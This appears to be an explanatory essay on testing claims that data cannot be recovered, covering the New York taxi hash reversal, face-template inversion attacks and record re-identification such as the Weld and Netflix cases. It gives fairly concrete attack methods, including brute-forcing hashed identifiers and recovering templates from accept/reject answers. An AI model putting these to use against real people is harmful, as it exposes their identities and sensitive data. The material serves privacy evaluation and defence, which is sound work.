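# How well claims that information cannot be recovered hold up under attack

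## Stating a claim that information cannot be recovered

Organisations that hold sensitive data often change it into another form and then state that nobody can get the original back. A bank keeps a list of numbers computed from a customer's face and deletes the photograph. A hospital strips the names from its records before passing them to researchers. A company alters its chatbot so that it stops reciting the details of someone who asked for erasure. Each organisation is making an irrecoverability claim, which states that a specified attacker, given what the organisation released or kept, cannot recover a specified piece of information.

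Claims that information cannot be recovered usually reach the public in a form that nobody could test. "The data is anonymous" doesn't specify an attacker or what information is protected, so no experiment could count against it. Inspecting the data does not help much either, because a skilled reader can sometimes decipher text that looks like noise. Cryptographers met this problem early and addressed it by defining what makes a scheme secure. *Introduction to Modern Cryptography*, by Katz and Lindell, gives the general form of these definitions, in which a scheme is secure if "no adversary of a specified power can achieve a specified break".

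### The five parts of a claim

Carried over to records, templates and AI models, that definition grows to five parts:

1. The thing released or kept, including backups and logs.
2. The information said to be gone.
3. The attacker model: the access, outside knowledge, skill, money and time that the claim grants the attacker.
4. What counts as success: an exact copy, a usable substitute, a link to a person, or the right answer to a yes/no question.
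5. The rate of success that the claimant will tolerate.

What is released is often a template or a model's weights rather than a spreadsheet. A template, or face embedding, is the list of numbers that a face recognition system stores in place of a photograph. A model's weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that determine its outputs. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the outputs fit a body of example data, and fine-tuning is a shorter round of further training on a smaller, chosen set. Unlearning changes a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data, the forget set, while it keeps what it learned from the rest, the retain set. This is very different from deleting a row from a database. Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) explain in *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* that a language model spreads a fact over many weights that also serve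 other facts, so there is no one place to erase.

Specifying which information cannot be recovered is harder than it sounds. Katz and Lindell have often asked students what secure encryption should mean. The usual first answer is that nobody can find the key, but a scheme that ignores the key and outputs the message unencrypted would meet that definition. If the requirement is instead that nobody can find the whole message, a scheme could reveal 90% of an employment contract, including the salary, and still pass. Even a scheme that protects every character might leak whether the salary is above $100,000. The definition they settle on requires that an attacker cannot compute any function of the message. People who publish data cannot promise that much, because they publish it so that others can learn something from it. They have to list what they promise to hide, such as the name, the diagnosis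 or the salary band.

Katz and Lindell allow an attacker model to include assumptions about the attacker's abilities but not about the attacker's strategy, because nobody can foresee every strategy. For AI models, the main assumption is how much access the attacker has. A black-box attacker can only send prompts and read the answers. A gray-box attacker also knows something about the model's design or which unlearning procedure the developer used, and a white-box attacker has the weights. Most published tests of unlearning assume black-box access, according to Shankar and colleagues, which is too weak an assumption for any model that people can download. The attacker's outside knowledge matters as much as access. *Privacy, ethics, and data access* (2018), an account of one release of social science data, points out that a dataset's safety depends on all the other data that exist now or may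 exist later. A claim about records therefore needs to state the date it applies to.

A usable attacker model can be short. *FaceLinkGen* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested systems that let a service check a customer's face without seeing it. The attacker is the service provider, which follows the rules but wants to see the face. It can run the protection software on photographs it chooses, but it cannot look inside the software or learn its random choices.

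Their results also show that a defence can appear to work if the tester counts only an exact copy of the original as a successful attack. One of the systems, DecoyFace, works another person's face into the protected template. When the team trained a network to rebuild the original photograph, it produced the decoy, and a commercial face-matching service accepted only 1.4% of the results as the enrolled person. When the team instead aimed for any picture of the right person, an attack called template inversion, the service accepted 81.0%. The team rebuilt DecoyFace from its published description, so the exact figures may not carry over to the original system, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain.

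The last part of the claim is the rate of recovery it tolerates. It is rarely honest to claim a rate of zero, and a small percentage can still mean many people. If ten million faces are enrolled, a tolerance of 0.1% allows ten thousand of them to be recovered. Whoever states the rate should also say whether it is a percentage of attempts, records or people.

### Measures of attack success

Suppose an attacker holds 100,000 medical records and wants to know which of them a company used to train a model. The company used 1,000 of them. The attack flags 1,090 records, of which 100 were in the training data and 990 were not.

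The true positive rate, also called recall, is the share of real cases that the attack catches, here 100 of 1,000, or 10%. The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that the attack wrongly flags, here 990 of 99,000, or 1%. Precision is the share of flagged records that are real cases, here only about 9%, so an accusation based on this attack would be wrong about ten times out of eleven. Precision also depends on the mix of cases and non-cases in the pool. If the same attack were run on 1,000 real cases and 1,000 others, it would flag 100 of the former and 10 of the latter, and its precision would be 91% even though the attack had not improved. A precision figure is therefore of little use without the make-up of the pool.

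Most attacks give each record a score, and the attacker chooses how high a score must be to count as a hit. AUC summarises performance over every possible threshold. It is the probability that the attack scores a random real case above a random non-case, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Because AUC is an average, it can hide a serious leak. If an attack recognises one real case in ten with certainty and can only guess at the other nine, its AUC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. That looks almost harmless, even though a tenth of the people in the data are fully exposed. For a claim meant to protect each person, the true positive rate at a very low false positive rate is more informative.

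In matching tasks, where the attacker searches a gallery for one person, testers often report Recall@1, the share of searches in which the top result is the right person.

### The comparison case

Readers can interpret these numbers only if they know how well the attacker could have guessed without the attack. For example, an attack that identifies a patient's sex correctly half the time has recovered nothing, because a coin flip would be right as often.

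In 1977, the statistician Tore Dalenius proposed a strict standard that access to a statistical database should not let anyone learn anything about an individual that they could not have learned without it. Dwork and Naor (2010), in *On the Difficulties of Disclosure Prevention in Statistical Databases*, proved that no useful database can meet this standard. In their example, the radio host Terry Gross's exact height is secret, but an attacker knows that she is two inches shorter than the average Lithuanian woman. This fact reveals almost nothing by itself, but with a published table of average heights by nationality, the attacker can work out her height. The theorem states that for any useful release, under some technical conditions, there is some piece of outside knowledge that gives an attacker a much higher chance of success with the release than without it. Dwork and Naor grant that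 the attacker in the proof is arguably contrived, but they conclude that any discussion of disclosure must take outside knowledge into account.

Still, it would be odd to say that the table violated Terry Gross's privacy. The average would be the same had nobody ever measured her. Dwork (2006), in *Differential Privacy*, accordingly moved the comparison from having the database or not to being in it or not, and asked how much a person's risk rises by taking part. (Differential privacy, the measure that came of this, is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change what a computation reveals.)

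The comparison case follows that move. It is the same dataset or model made without the information in question, and the attack earns credit only for the difference:

gain = success rate against the real thing − success rate in the comparison case

For an unlearned model, the comparison case is a model trained from scratch without the forget set. Unlearning is exact if its result matches that model and approximate otherwise. A face template holds only one person's data, so nothing remains when that data is left out, and the comparison case is guessing without the template.

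People easily confuse this subtraction with another one, which measures how much a new attack gains over an older tool. Guo and colleagues also attacked PerceptFace, a program that alters photographs so that friends still recognise the person but face recognition software does not. They searched a gallery of 107,676 images. When both the query and the matching photograph had gone through PerceptFace, their attack ranked the right person first in 91.1% of searches, and an ordinary face recogniser did so in 91.7%. The new attack gained nothing, so the 91.1% should not be credited to it. PerceptFace still failed to stop off-the-shelf software from linking protected photographs of the same person, since a random pick from that gallery would succeed only about once in 108,000 tries. When only one of the two photographs was protected, the recogniser's success rate fell to 3.6%, while the attack's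 was 82.3%.

### A worked example: the New York taxi file

In 2014 Chris Whong used a freedom of information request to obtain the New York taxi commission's log of more than 173 million trips, and put it online. Each line gave the time and place of pick-up and drop-off. The commission had replaced the driver's licence number and the taxi's medallion number with two long codes made with a hash function called MD5.

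A hash function turns any input into a fixed-length code with no discernible pattern, and the same input always gives the same code. It is one-way, meaning that no practical method can recover the input from the code alone. This still holds for MD5. *Dual-Syncopation Meet-in-the-Middle Attacks* (Guo, Li and colleagues, 2026) improved on earlier attempts to invert the full function, but such attacks remain theoretical. The inversions carried out in practice cover fewer than half of MD5's 64 steps.

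Vijay Pandurangan, a software engineer, recovered the numbers without reversing the hash function. He noticed that one suspiciously busy driver's code was the MD5 hash of the character "0", and realised he could identify the other codes by hashing every possible number. Licence numbers have six digits, or seven beginning with a 5, which by his count allows about 3 million. Medallion numbers follow a few fixed patterns of letters and digits, which allow about 19 million. He hashed all 22 million possibilities in under two minutes and looked up each code from the file in the resulting list. Replacing the codes throughout the file took about ten computers less than an hour. Public records link licence numbers to drivers' names, so anyone could then work out who had driven each trip and roughly what the driver earned.

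The two-minute figure is out of date. A single consumer graphics card sold in 2025 computes about 216 billion MD5 hashes a second, so it could hash the whole set in about a ten-thousandth of a second.

Written out in five parts, the commission's claim would have been roughly that a member of the public who has the trip file and an ordinary computer, and knows how New York numbers its taxis, cannot find the exact licence number behind a code more often than by luck. Writing this out would likely have prompted the commission to count the possible numbers. The comparison case is the same file without the two coded columns, where a blind guess at a licence number is right about once in 3 million tries. With the codes, the attack succeeds every time. Other leaks are not caused by the hash, because they would remain in the comparison case. For example, someone who saw a passenger get into a cab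 at a known place and minute could look for that trip in either version of the file.

How hard an input is to guess depends on the inputs, not on whether the function is one-way. Dwork and Naor measure this difficulty by min-entropy, which is −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability of the most likely input. The min-entropy of 3 million licence numbers is about 21.5 bits if all are equally likely, and lower otherwise. The 128-bit length of an MD5 code does not increase it. Ed Felten, then chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, made the same point on the FTC's blog two years before the taxi file was released. He wrote that there are only a billion possible Social Security numbers and that a laptop can hash them all in less time than it takes to get a cup of coffee. In 2024, FTC staff wrote that it takes seconds.

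The usual remedy is a "salt", a long random string added to each number before hashing. Schneier on Security's *Risks of Not Understanding a One-Way Function* (2014) blames the taxi failure on the lack of one. But a salt would have prevented the failure only if it stayed secret, because an attacker who had it could hash every possible number with it, just as before. Pandurangan would have given each driver a random number, or encrypted the licence numbers under a secret key.

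A claim that hashed data cannot be linked to a person may fail even if nobody cracks the hash. A company that already holds a list of email addresses can hash them and look for matches. The FTC alleged in 2022 that BetterHelp, an online counselling service, had sent Facebook the hashed email addresses of people who used it, knowing that Facebook would undo the hashing and so learn who was seeking counselling.

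### Three grounds for a claim

Readers still need a reason to believe a claim that states all five parts. People offer three kinds of reasons: nobody has recovered the information, attackers have tried and failed, or there is a proof of the claim.

"Nobody has managed it" describes only past attempts, and how much it tells us depends on who tried. It was presumably true of the taxi codes until Pandurangan opened the file. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that while testing unreleased models they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and, in the companies' words, "have always existed".

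A statement that attackers tried and failed reports an experiment, which others can examine and repeat. How much it shows depends on how the attack was carried out. The designers of MinusFace, another of the protected face systems, reported that a standard reconstruction network could not recover faces from its templates. In their face recognition study, Guo and colleagues trained the same kind of network the original way, and 0% of its reconstructions passed the commercial matcher. When they added a normalisation step and a better training algorithm, 99.8% passed against the same defence. Skilled and sustained attempts can also miss a better attack. HAWK, a digital signature scheme under review as a possible US standard, had been through two years of expert scrutiny. *Claude Mythos Shows AI Can Outpace Human Cryptography Research* (Paganini, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model, working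 mostly on its own, then found a better attack than the reviewers had.

A proof has the form "if assumption X is true, construction Y is secure according to the given definition". It usually shows how anyone who could break Y could use that ability to refute X. It covers every strategy available to the specified attacker, including those nobody has thought of, but nothing outside the definition. Katz and Lindell give the example of encryption schemes that were proven secure and then used on smart cards, where attackers worked out the key by measuring the card's power consumption. The proofs were correct, but the definition did not account for attackers who could take such measurements. In most of modern cryptography, assumption X is itself unproven, and people trust it because many have tried to refute it and failed.

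## Testing whether a face template can be turned back into a face

Around 2003, the companies that sold face and fingerprint recognition software agreed that nobody could rebuild a picture of a person from a template. *Sample Images can be Independently Restored from Face Recognition Templates* (Adler, 2003) lists their four reasons. A template records features, such as the points where fingerprint ridges end or divide, and contains no piece of the image. The software computes it from a small part of the image. The template takes up a few hundred bytes, far less than a photograph. Each vendor kept its storage format secret, so an outsider would not know how to read a template. Customers therefore treated templates as data that identified nobody, much like hashed passwords.

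Three of these reasons concern how little of the photograph survives in the template. They make it doubtful that anyone could recover the exact photograph, but an attacker who wants to log in as someone, or to learn what she looks like, can use a substitute. The secret format hinders only attackers who try to read the template, and Andy Adler, an engineer at the University of Ottawa, did not need to read it.

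### Adler's attack

The software that Adler attacked would compare any image he uploaded with a stored person and return a match score. He began with his own collection of face photographs, cropped and scaled alike, and computed 300 "eigenfaces" from them. An eigenface is a blurry, face-like pattern, and a suitable mix of eigenfaces approximates almost any face. The attack then had three steps:

1. Upload every photograph in the collection and keep the one with the highest score.
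2. Add a little of one eigenface to it, in several strengths, and get a score for each version.
3. Keep the best version and repeat with another eigenface until the score stops rising.

In one run, the match score rose from 0.72, which for that software indicated two very different people, to 0.94, a very likely match. Encrypting the stored templates would not have stopped the attack, because the system itself compares the faces and returns the score.

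Adler (2003) tested three commercial face recognition products in *Can sample images be regenerated from biometric templates?* Every regenerated image matched its target with more than 99.9% confidence after about 40,000 comparisons. Whether this refutes the vendors depends on what they meant. A consultancy, the International Biometric Group, had distinguished between an image that merely fools the software, one that roughly resembles the person, and one virtually identical to the original. Adler's images fooled the software and somewhat resembled the target. The eyebrows, eyes, nose and head shape became more like the target's, while the background and facial hair stayed as they were in the starting photograph. Adler conceded that the results did not look much like the originals.

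An industry specification, BioAPI, recommended that systems return only rounded scores, stating that this "eliminates this method of attack". Most small changes to an image would then leave the score unchanged, so the attacker could not tell which ones improved the match. Adler, in *Images can be regenerated from quantized biometric match score data*, got around this by adding noise to one quarter of the image until the rounded score dropped by one step. The unrounded score was then close to the rounding threshold, so a small improvement in the opposite quarter was enough to raise the rounded score again. Rounding slowed the attack but did not prevent it.

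### Learned attacks

Adler's method has to start again for each victim, but later attackers do most of the work once, before they have a victim. They run tens of thousands of public photographs through the recogniser to get a template for each. They then train a network to convert each template into an input for an image generator, a separate program that already draws realistic faces, so that the generated picture resembles the original photograph. When a template leaks, they feed it to the network, and the generator produces a face within seconds.

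Researchers test a reconstructed face by submitting it to a recogniser with a stated false match rate, the share of comparisons between two different people that it wrongly accepts. At a rate of 0.1%, a stranger's photograph passes about once in a thousand tries, and researchers compare the reconstructions' pass rate with this baseline. A reconstruction can also pass without looking like the person, because it matches peculiarities of one recogniser or of the photograph used to make the template. Careful tests therefore also use other photographs of the same person and recognisers that were not used to train the reconstruction method.

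Researchers at Idiap, a Swiss institute, have published a series of these attacks. In *Face Reconstruction from Face Embeddings using Adapter to a Face Foundation Model*, Otroshi Shahreza, George and Marcel (2024) describe one that needs very little training. They used Arc2Face, a generator that others had trained on 42 million face images to draw a person from one particular kind of template. They only had to train a single 512 × 512 table of numbers to translate the victim system's templates into that kind. After 0.38 seconds of training on 600 photographs with a consumer graphics card, 90.8% of their reconstructions passed, compared with 95.7% after training on the full set.

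Two recent attacks aim to recover finer detail. *CLIP-FTI* (Dai, Shen and colleagues, 2025) trains a network to predict a verbal description of the eyes, nose and mouth from the template, then uses that description to guide the generator. *LBFTI* (Shen, Gan and Xia, 2026) generates the eyebrows, eyes, nose, mouth and skin separately and then merges them. The table gives success rates for templates from ArcFace, a widely used recogniser, at a false match rate of 0.1%. The photographs come from Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a standard set of 13,233 pictures collected from the web.

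| Attack | Same recogniser, same photograph | Same recogniser, another photograph | Other recognisers, same photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idiap's 2023 attack, as measured in three papers | 77.1–99.8% | 46.6–69.8% | 16.9–84.9% |
| Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues | 95.7% | no figure | 52.5–92.4% |
| Dai and colleagues | 99.4% | 81.7% | 27.6–91.6% |
| Shen and colleagues | 99.9% | 95.1% | 99.4% (one recogniser) |

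The rows are not directly comparable. The same 2023 attack scored 77.1% in one paper, 95.0% in another and 99.8% in a third, probably in part because the teams trained it differently. Shen and colleagues trained it against ArcFace itself, while Dai and colleagues used another recogniser as a stand-in, as an attacker would have to if the victim's software were closed.

Results also fall sharply on harder photographs. On AgeDB, a collection in which the pictures of one person can be decades apart, only 33.0% of the faces that Shen and colleagues reconstructed matched another photograph of the person, against 95.1% on LFW. When Dai and colleagues tried their AgeDB reconstructions on GhostNet, a small recogniser of a different design, 1.3% passed. That is thirteen times the false match rate, but still too low to be of much use to an attacker.

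Han, Li and Denzler (2026), in *Realistic Face Reconstruction from Facial Embeddings via Diffusion Models*, used a diffusion model, a generator that starts from random noise and removes it step by step. When they attacked an ordinary recogniser, 83.7% of their reconstructed faces on average passed four other recognisers, though at a laxer false match rate of 1%. They also ran a control that most such papers lack, feeding leaked templates to the generator without the trained translation. About 1% of the resulting faces should have passed if they were no better than strangers' photographs, but 7.5% did. Measured against this control, the attack gained about 76 points, rather than the 83 implied by the nominal false match rate.

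### Protected templates

Ordinary templates can be inverted, so the claim worth testing today is usually about a template with added protection. The standard ISO/IEC 24745 lists three properties that such protection should have. Irreversibility means that nobody can recover the face or the original template from the protected one. Unlinkability means that someone with protected templates from two systems cannot tell which belong to the same person. Renewability means that an operator can cancel a leaked template and issue a new one from the same face, which matters because people cannot change their faces as they would a password.

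In the full-disclosure test of ISO/IEC 30136, a companion standard on testing, the attacker has the protected templates, the algorithm and all the secret keys or parameters. If a scheme passes, its protection does not depend on keeping any of these secret. A scheme that fails may still protect people, but only while its secrets stay secret, and any claim that the face cannot be recovered should state that condition.

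Han and colleagues tested their attack on three schemes that scramble templates. Against MLP-Hash, between 54.7% and 82.1% of the faces passed, depending on the recogniser. But MLP-Hash is supposed to use different random numbers for each user, and the team used the same ones for everyone, so this result applies only to that configuration. PolyProtect and SlerpFace did much better on three of the four recognisers, where between 5.6% and 15.4% passed. The untrained control reached 4.2% to 11.4% on the same three, so the attack gained at most about five percentage points. On the fourth, a compact recogniser designed for phones, 50.3% passed against PolyProtect and 79.4% against SlerpFace. Averaging over the four recognisers would hide this weakness, which matters because an attacker needs only one system to accept the face.

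### FaceLinkGen

In the FaceLinkGen study, the broadest recent test of systems that protect a face before it leaves the user's device, Guo and colleagues attacked three systems. PartialFace and MinusFace are both based on the assumption that people recognise a face by its broad areas of light and dark, while machines recognise it by its fine detail. PartialFace discards the broad areas and shuffles the rest. MinusFace redraws the face with a network, keeps only the difference between the redrawn face and the original, and shuffles that. DecoyFace, described earlier, mixes in another person's face. The team left out a fourth system, FracFace, because neither its published code nor their own version reproduced its reported results.

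Their attack uses distillation, which means training one network to imitate another's output. They copied an ordinary face recogniser, gave the original a public photograph and the copy the protected version of the same photograph, and trained the copy until the two outputs agreed. After training on 30,000 people, the copy could convert a stranger's protected template into an unprotected one, from which Arc2Face generated a face. The team then used two commercial services, Face++ and Amazon's, to check whether the generated face and a real photograph showed the same person.

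| Share accepted as the right person | MinusFace | PartialFace | DecoyFace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face++, original photograph | 98.0% | 99.4% | 81.0% |
| Amazon, original photograph | 99.4% | 99.6% | 74.9% |
| Amazon, another photograph | 78.4% | 89.0% | 41.9% |

Even with unprotected templates, the same generator succeeded only 92.6% of the time when Amazon compared the generated faces with another photograph. PartialFace therefore removed almost nothing that the attack needed. DecoyFace cut the success rate by more than half, but its users would hardly consider that protection.

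The attack also works with little data. Against MinusFace, it came close to its full success rate with two photographs each of about 2,000 people, so a limit on access to the protection software would have to be well under a few thousand uses to be effective. The attacker can also learn about a person without reconstructing their face. A small add-on to the copied network correctly identified the person's sex from the protected templates in 89% to 93% of cases, compared with 94% from the raw photographs.

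The team trained a similar network against PerceptFace and three other programs that alter photographs to defeat face recognition software. When only one of the two photographs being compared was altered, an ordinary recogniser ranked the right person first in at most 3.6% of searches. The attack did so in 48.4% to 89.6% of searches, depending on the program.

The designers' own tests missed these leaks. The tests of MinusFace and PartialFace used badly trained attacking networks, and the test of DecoyFace counted an attack as successful only if it produced a copy of the original photograph.

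Two common measures of such resistance, PSNR and SSIM, also give high scores only to close copies of the original image. PSNR summarises the pixel-by-pixel differences between two images, while SSIM compares brightness, contrast and structure in small patches. A new picture of the right person in a different pose and lighting scores badly on both. The reconstructions that Dai and colleagues made from ordinary templates averaged 0.25 on a version of SSIM where 1 means identical, but 99.4% of them passed as the enrolled person.

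### Attacks that need only a yes or no

Rounding the match score slowed Adler's attack. Some recent systems round it as far as possible, to "accepted" or "rejected", and also compare templates under fully homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read. In *Reconstructing Protected Biometric Templates from Binary Authentication Results*, Rahimi, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2026) still recovered the templates without breaking the encryption.

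They treat the problem as geometry. A template of 512 numbers is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and the system accepts any point within some distance T of the enrolled template f. The accepted points fill a ball with f at its centre. The attacker first submits templates of different faces until the system accepts one, which takes about 1,000 attempts at a false match rate of 0.1%. From that point the attacker moves in a random direction until the system says no, and halves the interval 20 times to locate the surface of the ball. Repeating this gives 513 surface points q₁ to q₅₁₃, all equally far from f. Writing out the squared distances and subtracting one equation from another removes both T and the squared length of f:

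2 f · (q₅₁₃ − qᵢ) = |q₅₁₃|² − |qᵢ|²

This leaves 512 linear equations in 512 unknowns, which a computer solves at once. The attack takes about 1,000 + 20 × 513 = 11,260 attempts. In tests on 300 people, the recovered templates were practically exact. The team then generated faces from the templates and tried them on the same recogniser at the 0.1% setting, where at least 99% passed. With both a different photograph and a different recogniser, 55% passed in one direction and 33.6% in the other.

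The attacker in this experiment can submit any list of numbers as a template. Someone standing in front of a camera cannot do this, because it requires control of the sensor or the software behind it. The proofs behind encrypted matching cover the stored data and the computation, but not what an attacker can learn by combining thousands of correct answers.

### Too little entropy

Another way to protect a template is the fuzzy commitment, which is meant to protect faces as hashing protects passwords. Plain hashing fails because two photographs of one person never yield exactly the same template, and even a slight difference changes the hash completely. A fuzzy commitment instead turns the template into a string of bits b and picks a random codeword c from an error-correcting code. The codewords differ enough from one another that a computer can repair a damaged one. The system stores a hash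 of c and z, the bitwise difference between b and c. A new photograph gives a slightly different string b′, and combining b′ with z gives c with a few errors. The system uses the code to correct them, then checks the result against the stored hash.

If b were random, z would reveal nothing about it, but Keller, Osadchy and Dunkelman (2020) showed in *Fuzzy Commitments Offer Insufficient Protection to Biometric Templates Produced by Deep Learning* that faces are far from random. Their attacker, who knows how the system works, tries other people's faces from a collection until one opens the account. The repaired codeword then reveals the victim's exact bit string, and a network turns that into a face. In the simplest setting, at a false match rate of 0.1%, more than 78% of the reconstructions unlocked the account. Amazon's service accepted 64.8% of them as the person in the original photograph,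 and 44.6% when the team used another photograph.

This repeats the mistake of the New York taxi file. At a false match rate of 0.1%, about one face in a thousand will match, so an attacker has to guess only log₂ 1,000, or roughly 10 bits, compared with 21.5 for the taxi licence numbers. A longer bit string does not make guessing harder, just as MD5's 128 bits did not protect the taxi data. Anyone who has stolen both z and the hash can test faces on their own computer, where no login limit applies. Fuzzy extractors, a related construction with formal proofs, also need an input that is hard enough to guess.

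### What the attacker must have first

Vendors can fairly reply that nobody can invert a template they don't have, and that most of the work in an attack is getting one, by stealing a database or working inside the company. An outsider who relies on yes-or-no answers needs thousands of them. If a service allowed five attempts a day on each account, 11,260 attempts would take more than six years. The limit has to count every attempt, not just consecutive failures, because many of the attack's queries succeed. A stricter threshold also helps, because at a false match rate of one in a million, finding the first accepted face would take about a million tries. None of this stops the service provider, which is the attacker that encrypted matching and on-device protection are meant to keep out.

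Most of the experiments also bypass the camera. Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues insert the reconstructed image directly into the recognition software, and Keller and colleagues leave aside how an attacker would present a face to the system. Their success rates therefore don't measure how often an attacker could break into a phone or bank account, where a check for a live person may stop the attack.

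Vendors can correctly say that an attack on a compact template produces a look-alike, not the original photograph, because the template does not determine the pose, hair or background. Some reconstructions shown by Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues have the wrong age, and a few have the wrong ethnicity. But Guo and colleagues recovered the original picture from MinusFace and PartialFace templates, which are as large as an image. Even with compact templates, few customers who were told that a face "cannot be rebuilt" would be reassured to learn that an attacker could recover only a good likeness.

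### Whether a useful template must leak

Guo and colleagues give a general reason why this kind of protection keeps failing. A template that works for recognition must contain whatever distinguishes one person from another. If no secret key controls access to that information, anyone who can run the protection software can train a network to extract it, and existing generators can turn it into a recognisable face.

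Otroshi Shahreza and colleagues attacked six recognisers, and their results seem to support this. On LFW, the more accurate a recogniser was, the more vulnerable it was. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an attack counted as successful when the same recogniser accepted the reconstructed face, and a recogniser that often rejects the right person will tend to reject good reconstructions too.

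The evidence that a template containing identity can be drawn as a face comes from the systems tested so far. Nobody has proved that what machines use to tell people apart must also be what people see, and Guo and colleagues offer the close connection between the two as a hypothesis. Without a generator, a thief may be unable to draw an unknown face, but anyone with a keyless template and the software can check whether it belongs to someone in a collection of photographs. They can protect photographs of known people in the same way and look for a match, as Pandurangan did with taxi numbers. A keyless template that prevented this would be useless, because recognition is the same operation. A large collection will also produce false matches, a thousand per million strangers at the 0.1% setting.

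The argument does not extend to templates that are useful only with a secret key. Guo and colleagues recommend such keys, or a return to encrypted matching, for which they cite 2.83 milliseconds per comparison. A thief who has the template without the key then has nothing to compare it with. But someone must still run the matching, and the attack by Rahimi and colleagues showed that unlimited access to its results is as useful to an attacker as the template.

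The claim that still holds is thus much narrower than the one vendors made in 2003. It is that someone who steals the protected templates, but has neither the keys nor more than a few attempts at the matching service, cannot produce a face that passes as the enrolled person noticeably more often than a stranger's would. For encrypted templates, this depends on the strength of the encryption. For scrambling schemes such as PolyProtect and SlerpFace, the evidence comes from only a handful of attacks, and in the tests by Han and colleagues one recogniser in four already accepted at least half of the faces.

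## Testing whether anonymized records can be tied back to people

Re-identification means tying an anonymized record, such as a medical record without a name, to a person. To do this, an attacker needs a second file that contains names and shares some columns with the medical file. Similarly, someone who steals a face template can't identify anyone from it without photographs to compare it with.

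### Quasi-identifiers and k-anonymity

In the mid-1990s the Massachusetts Group Insurance Commission, which bought health insurance for state employees, released medical records covering about 135,000 employees and relatives. It had removed the names but left each patient's ZIP code, birth date and sex. Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student at MIT, paid $20 for the voter list of Cambridge, where the governor, William Weld, lived. The list included the same three facts next to each name. Sweeney recounts in *k-Anonymity* (2002) that six people on the list shared Weld's birth date, three of them were men, and Weld was the only one of the three in his ZIP code. She could therefore pick out his medical records.

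Researchers call fields such as ZIP code, birth date and sex quasi-identifiers, because each is harmless alone but together they can single someone out. In *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000), Sweeney used 1990 census data to estimate that 87% of Americans had a combination of these three that nobody else shared. Philippe Golle repeated the calculation in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population* (2006) and got 61% for the 1990 census and 63% for 2000.

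The share of people who are unique by ZIP code, birth date and sex depends strongly on how many people live in each ZIP code. Eighty years of birth dates and two sexes give 365 × 80 × 2 = 58,400 combinations. If births were spread evenly, a resident of a ZIP code with 10,000 people would have a probability of about e^(−10,000/58,400), or 84%, of sharing their combination with no one else there. With 25,000 people, the probability would be about 65%.

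Even a unique match may be wrong if the second file is incomplete. Daniel Barth-Jones pointed out in *The 'Re-Identification' of Governor William Weld's Medical Information* (2012) that Cambridge had nearly 100,000 residents but only about 54,000 were on the voter list. Another man with Weld's birth date and ZIP code could have lived there without registering to vote. Newspaper reports of Weld's collapse and hospital visit made the match easy to confirm, but for an ordinary resident Sweeney would have had only a probable match.

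Her remedy was k-anonymity. The publisher blurs the quasi-identifiers until every combination in the file belongs to at least k records. This invented table meets the standard for k = 3:

| ZIP code | Age | Sex | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0213* | 30–39 | F | Hepatitis C |
| 0213* | 30–39 | F | Hepatitis C |
| 0213* | 30–39 | F | Hepatitis C |
| 0214* | 40–49 | M | Asthma |
| 0214* | 40–49 | M | Diabetes |
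| 0214* | 40–49 | M | Broken hip |

Suppose a manager knows that a 34-year-old colleague from ZIP code 02139 is in the data. He cannot tell which of the first three rows is hers, but all three have the same diagnosis, so he learns her diagnosis anyway. Machanavajjhala and colleagues described this homogeneity attack in *l-Diversity* (2007) and proposed that each group should also contain several different diagnoses. That helps only if the diagnoses are not too similar. If the three women had hepatitis B, hepatitis C and cirrhosis, the manager would still learn that his colleague had a liver disease. An attacker may also know enough to rule out some of the diagnoses.

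### When any column can identify someone

To apply k-anonymity, a publisher has to know in advance which columns an attacker could look up. In the file Netflix released in 2006, an attacker could use almost any column to identify someone. Netflix wanted outsiders to help improve its film recommendations, so it published 100 million dated ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without their names. It told customers that even people who knew all their own ratings probably couldn't find themselves reliably, because the file covered only a small sample of subscribers and some of the data had been altered.

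Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, tested that claim. Their attacker knows a few films that the target has rated, and roughly when. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. It gives every record in the file points for each known film that the record contains, with more points the closer the rating and date.
2. It multiplies the points for each film by 1/log(n), where n is the number of subscribers who rated it. A film with 100 ratings therefore counts 2.5 times as much as one with 100,000.
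3. It compares the two highest-scoring records. If the gap between them is less than 1.5 standard deviations of all the scores, it reports no match.

The last step is to test whether releasing only a sample of the records protects people. About seven in eight subscribers were not in the file, and a carelessly designed algorithm would have matched them to somebody else. Narayanan and Shmatikov gave their algorithm facts from a random record, then deleted the record and tried again. In most cases the algorithm found the record when it was there and reported no match when it was not.

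An attacker who knew eight ratings, two of them possibly wrong, and their dates to within 14 days could single out 99% of the records. Two ratings with dates to within three days were enough for 68%. Without any dates, eight films, six of them correct, were enough to single out 84% of subscribers, provided the films were outside the 500 most rated. Netflix's alterations made little difference. The researchers located the records of two acquaintances and found that at most 1 of 306 ratings had changed in one, and 5 of 229 in the other.

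In these experiments, the attacker's knowledge came from the target record itself. The percentages therefore show how distinctive the records are, not how often an outsider could learn enough to find one. For a more realistic test, the pair took a few dozen people who had posted public ratings on the film website IMDb. Two of them had a best match that stood 28 and 15 standard deviations ahead of the runner-up, while for nearly everyone else the gap was at most 2. Nobody confirmed the two identifications, but chance is a very unlikely explanation for gaps of that size. (Film ratings come in neat columns, but Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, used language models to match people from ordinary text.)

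Location data is just as distinctive. In *Unique in the Crowd* (2013), de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues studied 15 months of phone records from 1.5 million people in a small European country. The records gave the hour and the nearest antenna each time someone used their phone. Four of these points, chosen at random, were enough to single out 95% of people, and two were enough for more than half. Making the data coarser reduced uniqueness only slowly, by roughly the tenth root of the resolution, so data ten times coarser would keep about 79% (10^(−0.1)) of its uniqueness.

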